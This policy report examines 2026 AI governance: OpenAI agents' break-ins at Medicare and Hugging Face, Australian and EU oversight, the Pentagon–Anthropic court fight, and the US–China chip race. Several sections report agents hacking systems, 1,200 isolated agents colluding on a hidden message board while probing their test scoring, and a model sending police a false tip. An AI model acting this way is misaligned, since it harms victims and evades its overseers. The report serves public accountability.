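A parliamentary committee on AI, with 12 members from the Labor and Liberal parties and the independents, questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon apologised and said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed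 that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

| Channel | What it found out, and when | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own review | The breach, by 12 August | Any record inside the company |
| Services Australia | The flaw, from OpenAI's email; confirmed on 15 September | Nothing from OpenAI, though it could repair its own portal |
| Prime minister and cabinet | The breach, about 19 September | A review by government agencies, but no AI incident report from OpenAI |
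| Federal police | No formal report of a crime, so no investigation | Evidence, if they had opened a case |
| Parliamentary committee | OpenAI's reasons for the delay, on 6 October | Little from executives who stay abroad |
| Senator's request for documents | Almost 100 pages of emails and texts, released on 23 November | Government papers, not OpenAI's |
| Press | The text of OpenAI's email, which ABC News obtained | Nothing |

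No democratic channel discovered the breach, but parliament and the press exposed the delays, including the government's own, and made it harder to sustain an evasive account. They also pushed ministers towards a law. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise developers that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Officials will also consider a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

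These are still plans. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations ask officials to "consider" mandatory reporting and create no duty yet. The legislation is due in 2027. OpenAI has faced no penalty, and when reporters asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had broken no law, he did not answer directly. The government has kept the full review secret, so the public cannot check Marles's claim that it shows Australia's cybersecurity protections are "really good". The government missed the break-in for twelve weeks, which casts doubt on that claim.

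The American state laws might not have helped either. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk, and as far as anyone knows, the agent at Medicare caused none of these. A reporting duty for agents has to cover minor break-ins too, because the harm in any one case depends partly on what happened to be on the server.

### Did openness bring correction after the Hugging Face attack?

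OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In the Medicare case, by contrast, the victim did not know that it had been attacked.

The disclosure led to further discoveries. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching its records after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts of its models' activity, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. At the end of July the company revealed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents that most of them might otherwise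 never have discovered.

Outside investigators then added facts that the companies' first announcements lacked. OpenAI, the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, all published reports on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them. The discovery of the message board is more useful to other laboratories than the fact of the hack alone, because any developer that runs many agents at once can check whether they have found a way to communicate.

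OpenAI did change some of its practices. It paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It now monitors models in real time while they train, and an alarm goes off if they misuse the internet. When an agent broke into a New South Wales government system around the end of September, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours, compared with 29 days in the Medicare case.

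Publicity seems to have fixed the reporting much faster than the agents' behaviour. The New South Wales break-in happened more than two months after the Hugging Face incident. In October, according to Engadget, Anthropic's models tried to get into government sites, and one sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. No official ordered the pause or the monitoring. OpenAI chose both under pressure from the press, its customers and several governments, and could drop them when the pressure fades.

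### What silence from a closed system shows

This record affects any comparison between democracies and autocracies. American laboratories have had a string of public failures, but laboratories with no reported failures are not necessarily safer, because incidents in a closed system may go unreported. Even in Australia, the public did not hear until 10 September that an AI agent had broken into a Medicare portal by 19 June.

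A lack of reported incidents is stronger evidence that none occurred when more incidents become public. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a laboratory had a serious incident last year. If 90 per cent of such incidents become public, hearing of none lowers that chance to about 9 per cent. If only 5 per cent become public, hearing of none lowers it to about 49 per cent. Nobody knows the real rates for any country, but the share made public is likely to be lower where a victim that goes public might embarrass the authorities and where no hostile legislator can request relevant emails.

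When an autocracy corrects an AI failure in secret, people outside the company and the government can't learn from it. Anthropic searched its transcripts because it had read about a competitor's failure, and the owners of a hacked server abroad can't repair a flaw that a company and its regulator keep secret. Private correction can still fix problems, and a private order to fix a model may be quicker than a parliamentary hearing. Chinese rules, for example, require companies to report certain failures to the regulator, and officials may know of incidents that the public doesn't.

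Regime type is only part of the explanation. Outsiders can't see inside American laboratories either, and OpenAI knew about the Medicare incident for a month before it told the victim. Democracy gives victims, employees and reporters a better chance of publishing what they know, but it doesn't ensure that they find out about failures. The EU's requests for information may eventually allow a fairer comparison because they also went to Chinese companies, and a regulator that asks every company the same questions doesn't have to rely on the failures that newspapers report.

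### Too slow, too weak, too easy to lobby?

Critics say democratic oversight is too slow for AI. The EU took two years after adopting its AI Act to start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and it has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, to December 2027 and later. A formal case about events in July 2026 may not open until January 2027, and developers will have trained newer models by then.

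But most of that delay came before the regulator had its powers. The AI Office sent binding requests within four weeks of getting them, and the FTC could start at once because it was using an existing law. This suggests that legislators should give agencies broad powers early and let them work out the technical details later. The New South Wales case also shows that companies can move quickly when they expect trouble, and a deadline in law would make that expectation permanent.

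Governments' technical weakness is a more serious problem. Services Australia did not detect the agent and took five days to confirm a flaw that OpenAI had described to it in writing. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the new regulator's expert staff, "Where are those people in the plan?" Governments are trying to hire or borrow expertise. The Commission has a panel of 60 scientists, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models. Australia wants its AI Safety Institute to assess models independently.

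None of these bodies could repeat OpenAI's current search. In the week before the Australian hearing, the company said it was searching about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A regulator can realistically make the company do the search, check a sample of the results and punish false reports. That takes a few dozen capable people and the legal right to see the records. The EU already has that right.

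The objection about lobbying is the hardest to answer, because the companies know more than the legislators and also offer things governments want. Australia hopes AI companies will train models there, partly because it believes this would give it more access and influence. A government in that position has a reason to be lenient with them. Foreign governments can also apply pressure. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would probably make that dispute worse.

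Lobbying does not always succeed. AI companies want Australia to relax its copyright laws so that they can train on books and music. The government has said it will not weaken those laws, although it has explored ways to compensate at least some rights holders for local training. Public opinion gives politicians a reason to refuse. In an August survey by JWS Research, cited by The Straits Times, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity.

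OpenAI's policy paper argues that democratic governments, rather than any single laboratory or interest group, should decide how fast AI advances, because they can be open about their reasons, submit to independent scrutiny and change course when voters object. The argument is sound whoever makes it, and parts of the plan would burden OpenAI itself. The company would accept yearly audits, compulsory government evaluation of its strongest models before release and continued liability for severe harms.

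Other parts would suit OpenAI well. Congress would override state laws on the same frontier risks, so the company would have one legislature to persuade instead of many. The government evaluator could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty, so companies would have little reason to want the evaluator well funded. OpenAI also asks for tighter export controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Because the government could not stop any release, it would not control the pace of AI as the paper's opening pages promise, and Congress would have to pass another law to slow development.

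In a paper published on 2 June, OpenAI proposed that companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". Seventeen days later, an unreleased model broke into the Medicare portal, a breach the rule would not have covered. The paper also proposes periodic outside assessments of powerful models that companies use internally, but these are no substitute for a duty to warn the victim. OpenAI has since told the Australian committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. Whether it accepts a rule that covers models still in training will show how far its position has changed.

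## How much control has the US executive taken over AI companies?

In 2026 the US executive used its power as a customer against one AI company, Anthropic, and asked the rest of the industry for voluntary cooperation. One court struck down the broadest measures against Anthropic, and another upheld a narrower ban that still applies. The executive took all of these steps without a new act of Congress.

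### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. Officials vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret clearance while both limits were in place.

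In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans from them.

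On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Secretary of War, in the administration's terms) ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree.

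Hegseth threatened that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other customers, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is uncertain whether the act can force a company to sell on terms it has rejected, and Hegseth chose the designation. The court later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

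Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### From a contract dispute to a ban

Before the deadline, at 3.47 pm on 27 February, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against Anthropic, with civil and criminal consequences, if it did not help during the phase-out.

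A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation on X. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would stop a cloud company that sells storage to the army from renting servers to Anthropic, or a maker of military boots from using Claude for its payroll. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

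Agencies began to comply the same day. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, the Treasury followed on Monday, and the State Department messaged staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP".

Michael wrote the justification later, in a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. In the memo, Michael described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, warned that it could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

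### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The difference in the laws' wording decided much of the litigation. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (the 2018 Act) covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it.

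In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and issued her full ruling on 27 August. By then the government had abandoned its main technical claim, because Anthropic had shown that it could not access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future update, and said it could no longer trust the company. Lin found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, that the government should have heard the company before acting, and that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a risk. Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors' private dealings with Anthropic.

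Lin ruled only partly for Anthropic. She held that the company had not proved its claim that Trump had no legal power to order all agencies to drop a supplier. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

The case under the 2018 Act went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

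Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant under the 2018 Act. They said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which dealt with a law that does require hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), she read "manipulate" in light of the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously", and warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces terms the government dislikes.

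The courts disagree about the government's motive. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that they acted because contract negotiations had failed. A contract dispute could explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it does not explain a ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and thousands of private companies. Michael's complaint about the press also makes it hard to believe that Anthropic's public statements played no part.

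For now, the government has most of what it needs to keep Claude out of military work. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) observes that the government had to win only once. The D.C. ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government, and it applies to contractors only in their work on federal contracts. But the National Law Review notes that it is unsettled whether such work includes, for example, using an accounting tool that runs on Claude and indirectly supports a contract. Some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe, which would bring back part of the boycott that Lin struck down.

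The ruling may matter more for other companies. The National Law Review argues that a software supplier could count as a supply chain risk if it can push updates or cut off a customer for not paying. Every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could start a case against any of them. It would still have to show that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available.

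On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the majority read the law so broadly that the other judges have a good reason to reconsider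 the ruling.

### The June directives and talk of shares

Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May setting up the voluntary review of new models, with a review window of 90 days. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called him to argue that the order would slow American laboratories in their race with China. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, according to Buntz (2026), in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*. The nearly identical order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days for review.

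Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop frontier models, so they helped shorten a review of their own products. Before making a formal rule, a federal agency normally has to publish a draft, take public comments and explain its changes. An executive order requires none of these steps, and the public learned of the calls from the press.

On 5 June Trump signed a second directive, on military and intelligence use of AI. It sets up a framework for supplying soldiers and intelligence staff with the most advanced and reliable systems "while ensuring their responsible use". The directive is addressed to officials, so it will affect companies through the contracts those officials write. After the Anthropic dispute, it matters most who decides what counts as responsible. Hegseth's January memo suggests that the Pentagon will want to decide this itself, with the law as the only outside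 limit.

The same day, Trump said he would explore a plan for AI companies to give the public a stake in them. Officials had already begun early talks with companies about selling shares to the government, according to Buntz, who relays a Reuters account of a report by the news site NOTUS. If companies gave shares to the public, the government might get no say in running them, whereas a government that buys shares usually negotiates for something in return. Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a compulsory version, a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock.

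The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that foreigners would stop trusting an AI company that the US government partly owned, much as Americans distrust the Chinese company Huawei. That could cost the companies more than the stake is worth, since they sell worldwide. But foreign customers already have reasons to worry about the US government's influence, and a small stake without voting rights would add little to it. The conflict of interest that Kalash warns of would be a bigger problem, because the administration would also be buying and reviewing the companies' models.

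### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House Accord of 29 September requires even less of companies than the June order requires of officials. Nobody can enforce the six signatories' promises as a contract with the government. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names Anthropic among the signatories and quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding". Anthropic signed this safety agreement with the president four days after his administration persuaded a court that the company was a security risk.

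On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement.

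The White House has released few details about the group. According to press reports, its charter would have it study threats to banking, energy, transport, farming and the water supply, as well as biosecurity. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group would also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a requirement would fill a gap, since OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in, but the group can only recommend it. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters, says the group will examine what the government can do under existing authorities, which may not allow it to impose a general reporting duty on private laboratories.

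Several task force members have a stake in the answers. Clayton's agencies want a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. Michael, a vice chair, wrote the memo against Anthropic. Andrew Ferguson, another vice chair, heads the FTC, which is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials often advise on matters they also handle, and their experience is useful. But no member reported so far represents Congress or the courts, and a company that disagrees with Michael about military contracts now also has to deal with him on general AI policy.

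### How far each step binds

| Step in 2026 | Legal authority | Does it bind? | Who can review it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to compel Anthropic, 24 February | Defense Production Act | No; Hegseth chose another route | A court, if he had acted | Described in court papers |
| Trump's order to all agencies, 27 February | None cited in the post | Agencies obeyed; a court has since barred them from carrying it out | Federal courts, through cases against the agencies | The full post |
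| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, 27 February | None, the California court found | No longer | Federal courts | The full post |
| Designation under Section 3252, 3 March | Section 3252 | No longer | Federal courts; Congress receives notice | The memo and letters, through the lawsuit |
| Designation under the 2018 Act, 3 March | 2018 Act | Yes, for Pentagon systems and contracts | The D.C. Circuit, then the Supreme Court | The court's reasons |
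| Review of models before release, 2 June | Executive order | Officials must offer it; companies may decline | Congress, through hearings or a new law | The order, but not the tests |
| Military and intelligence use, 5 June | Presidential directive | Officials only, though contracts can pass its terms on | Congress, through hearings and budgets | Its general aims |
| Talks on government shares, reported in June | None yet | No | Congress, if a deal needs new money or powers | Trump's remarks and press reports |
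| White House Accord, 29 September | None; a voluntary pledge | No | Company boards; regulators, if a company misleads the public | The pledge, but not necessarily the audits |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Presidential announcement | No; it gives advice | Trump and Wiles; Congress, through hearings | Membership and a reported charter |

Of the ten steps in the table, only the designation under the 2018 Act still restricts a company's business by law. However, companies have more reason to comply with the voluntary steps now that the government has shown what it may do to a supplier that refuses.

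### Accountable officials or an unchecked presidency?

Supporters of the administration think the elected government is reclaiming decisions that belong to it. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that a supplier who can withhold a critical technology or set conditions on its use puts troops at risk, even if it never intends sabotage.

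Voters can remove a president for misusing AI in war, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If that is accurate, the demand was unworkable, because no army can wait for a supplier to answer the phone during an attack.

However, the argument from civilian control of the military justifies much less than the administration did. The Pentagon could have bought from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude. Civilian control does not require a military supplier, such as a boot maker, to stop using Claude for unrelated work like payroll. Some national security veterans also oppose the government's position. Former CIA director Leon Panetta is among those who have urged the court to rehear the case,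 according to Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

"All lawful uses" also leaves the limits to the law, so the argument about elected officials depends on Congress writing suitable laws. If Congress has not decided how far the government may use AI to watch Americans, Hegseth and his staff, who are unelected, decide in practice.

Critics think control is moving to the presidency faster than Congress and the courts can check it. The evidence supports them more on Congress than on the courts. Section 3252 requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees, but Hegseth wrote to them only after announcing the designation, and his letters did not say which milder measures he had considered. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complains that the Super Intelligence Force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

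The courts acted more quickly, and Lin suspended the broadest measures about a month after Trump's post, soon enough to prevent most of the damage. The slower case did not help Anthropic. The designation under the 2018 Act stayed in force throughout, and the company may have to wait well into 2027 for a final ruling.

The critics are closer to the truth, but they overstate how much power the executive has gained. Developers can decline the June review, and a few phone calls from industry figures helped cut its length by two-thirds. A government that firmly controlled its AI companies would not have conceded so easily.

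Officials' discretion over individual companies has grown. They were lenient with laboratories whose leaders had influence with the president and severe with one that criticised him, and the D.C. ruling makes it easier for them to do this again. Lin found that the measures had already chilled speech. Other developers can see that public criticism is risky without losing a contract themselves. If they stayed silent, Congress and the press would lose well-informed critics. This harm is separate from the question of who should command the army, and it would be just as great under a president whom the companies liked.

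Congress could remove much of this discretion without limiting the Pentagon's freedom to choose suppliers. It could amend the 2018 Act to define "manipulate" as deceptive or hostile conduct, as Henderson read it, and to require a hearing before the government designates an American company, except in a documented emergency. Democrats could pass this amendment with their new majorities from January, but Trump could veto it, and they would need many Republican votes to override him. They will also have the power to summon Hegseth, Michael and Clayton.

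## What is the case for democracies leading in AI?

Many American AI executives and officials believe that democracies must build the most capable AI first and stay well ahead of China. Dario Amodei is the best-known advocate of this view. His company, Anthropic, made the fullest case for it in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, published in May 2026, which calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. By most measurements, the current American lead is well under a year, so the argument depends partly on whether the recommended policies could double or triple it.

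The argument spread in 2024. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would bring decisive military power, and that the United States needed a comfortable lead so that it could slow down for safety at the critical moment. In July, Sam Altman wrote in the Washington Post that the world faced a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian vision of AI. In October, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, keep it from adversaries and share the benefits with countries that joined. The physicist Max Tegmark, who considers the strategy contrary to US security interests, writes that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

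According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a general concern about misuse of AI in American policy narrowed to a concern about China in 2021 and 2022, and the first sweeping chip controls followed in October 2022. The executives were defending an existing policy and asking for more of it.

### Six premises

In its holders' terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI will soon be the main source of national power. Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.
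2. The political systems that produce the strongest models will shape the rules and norms for using them.
3. AI could automate repression. Dictators need police, censors and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders, and AI could replace them.
4. AI could shift the military balance quickly, because an army can put a new software capability into the field within weeks.
5. A close race discourages caution. Companies rush out models, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.
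6. A large lead gives democracies bargaining power, including over AI safety.

Therefore, advocates conclude, democracies should act now to build a large lead and keep it.

The other arguments for democracies leading in AI matter much less if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, because a year's lead would then bring profits rather than dominance. Amodei (2025) predicted in the Wall Street Journal that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. Even if that forecast is wrong, a lead could matter in cyber conflict. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist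 Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws.

A lead of a few months in AI could be valuable in hacking but nearly worthless in a drone war, at least until AI can run much of the factory. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that drone warfare requires mined minerals, factories and trained units, none of which a better model supplies by itself.

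The claim that builders shape the rules is partly right, because developers shape how their models behave. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, told Congress that the main sign of intervention his company found in Chinese models was an effort to make them conform to Party doctrine, and China's testing standard requires much the same. But a large market can also set rules for AI without building the best models, provided that companies want to sell there. The EU, for example, applies its AI Act to American and Chinese developers even though no European company leads the field.

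Fear of China has already weakened one American safeguard. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks used it in May to get the review of new models shortened. That supports the claim that races discourage caution, but it also counts against the proposed remedy, because the United States was ahead at the time, and opponents of a rule can always warn that the lead is shrinking. American laboratories also race each other. In November Amodei wrote that they are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A two-year lead over China would not change that. The more convincing argument for such a lead is that it would make it easier for Congress to pass a law that slowed all the American laboratories at once.

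The United States could use a lead to get an agreement with China if it had something to offer, such as chips or a slower American pace, and could credibly threaten to pull further ahead if China refused. There has been little chance to test this. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which suggests that modest cooperation does not need a lead of 12 months or more. But a treaty limiting what either side could build would be a much bigger concession.

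Amodei's trust in democracies is conditional. *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks the actors most likely to seize power with AI, and puts democracies with strong AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. Amodei compares democracies' AI arsenals to an immune system, which people need but which can attack the body. He therefore wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop agencies buying Americans' personal data in bulk for AI to analyse. These limits are essential to the case because, in Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, every leading laboratory is American. The democratic lead would mainly be a lead by companies under one government, whose own checks on power weakened sharply in 2025.

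### How advocates want to keep the lead

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor that policy can control. US export controls already cover both. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, Chinese manufacturers struggle to make advanced chips in quantity. They also can't yet produce enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic wants to close gaps in the rules on older chipmaking machines and on servicing them, since a factory can't run these machines for long without spare parts and engineers.

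Some members of Congress have proposed the Chip Security Act because smugglers are evading the sales ban on advanced chips. The bill would require location checks on the chips and make companies alert the government when they detect diversion, according to the transcript of a House hearing (U.S. Congress, 2025).

Remote use is a bigger gap in the controls, because US export law covers the sale of a chip but not access to it over the internet. According to Financial Times reporting cited by Anthropic, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. Closing this gap would require data-centre operators to check who their customers are, including operators in countries that have no dispute with China and welcome its business.

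Distillation is another way around the chip controls. Laboratories open thousands of accounts under false names to question a stronger model and collect its replies. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed about 16 million such exchanges by Chinese laboratories, some 13 million of them by MiniMax, which concentrated on coding agents. In September it reported a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* covers both disclosures and describes the defences. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters, called classifiers, to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these defences cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent.

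Even if that figure is right, hiding the reasoning protects some skills better than others. When a model works as a coding agent, the customer has to see which files it edits and which tests it runs, so a rival can copy those actions and run the code to check whether they worked. Chinese resellers also offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some sell their users' prompts and outputs as training data. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that distillation attacks are illegal and to make it easier for American laboratories to share information about them. A law would help against companies with business in the United States, but much less against an anonymous reseller.

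The last measure is to sell American AI abroad before Chinese companies win the customers with cheaper products. Anthropic's paper differs slightly here from the views of the company's chief executive, Amodei. He criticises treating AI as an instrument of trade policy, and wants a coalition whose members share chips and meet common standards against AI-powered repression. He has also warned that undemocratic governments could seize large data centres on their soil. Exports to Japan fit his plan, but selling thousands of advanced chips to a Gulf autocracy would create a risk of seizure as well as bring in revenue.

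### Do the chip controls work?

Anthropic cites an estimate, based on an analysis of the two companies' plans, that Huawei will produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Google and Amazon also make their own AI chips, so the total American advantage in production may be larger. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories also complain about a shortage of chips, and one at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

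But the 4 per cent covers one Chinese manufacturer's new chips, not all the compute that Chinese laboratories can use. They also have older stock, smuggled chips and rented machines abroad. Estimates that count more of these sources give a smaller gap:

- The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top US laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, including what the Chinese rent abroad, as ChinaTalk reports.
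- Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the national advantage at about nine to one.
- Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses ten to one.

Large numbers of advanced chips reach China despite the export controls. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. According to US officials and press reports, DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. Smuggling on that scale requires strong demand, so it is evidence that the controls are hurting China, even though it also shows that they are failing to keep chips out.

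Another objection is that scarcity makes Chinese companies stronger. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan describes laboratories getting more out of limited hardware and a national drive to make almost every part of the chip supply chain at home. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, and that algorithmic research requires compute. This reply is persuasive on efficiency, because American laboratories can run more experiments and copy whatever the Chinese publish, but it is less persuasive on chipmaking. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and those orders pay for Huawei's next factory. The effect would take years to show, so the 2027 forecast is little help in judging it.

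Advocates have sometimes made the case hard to test. When DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost in January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that its success made export controls even more important. If advocates treat Chinese weakness as evidence that the controls work and Chinese strength as a reason to tighten them, no result could count against the controls. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of this unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence.

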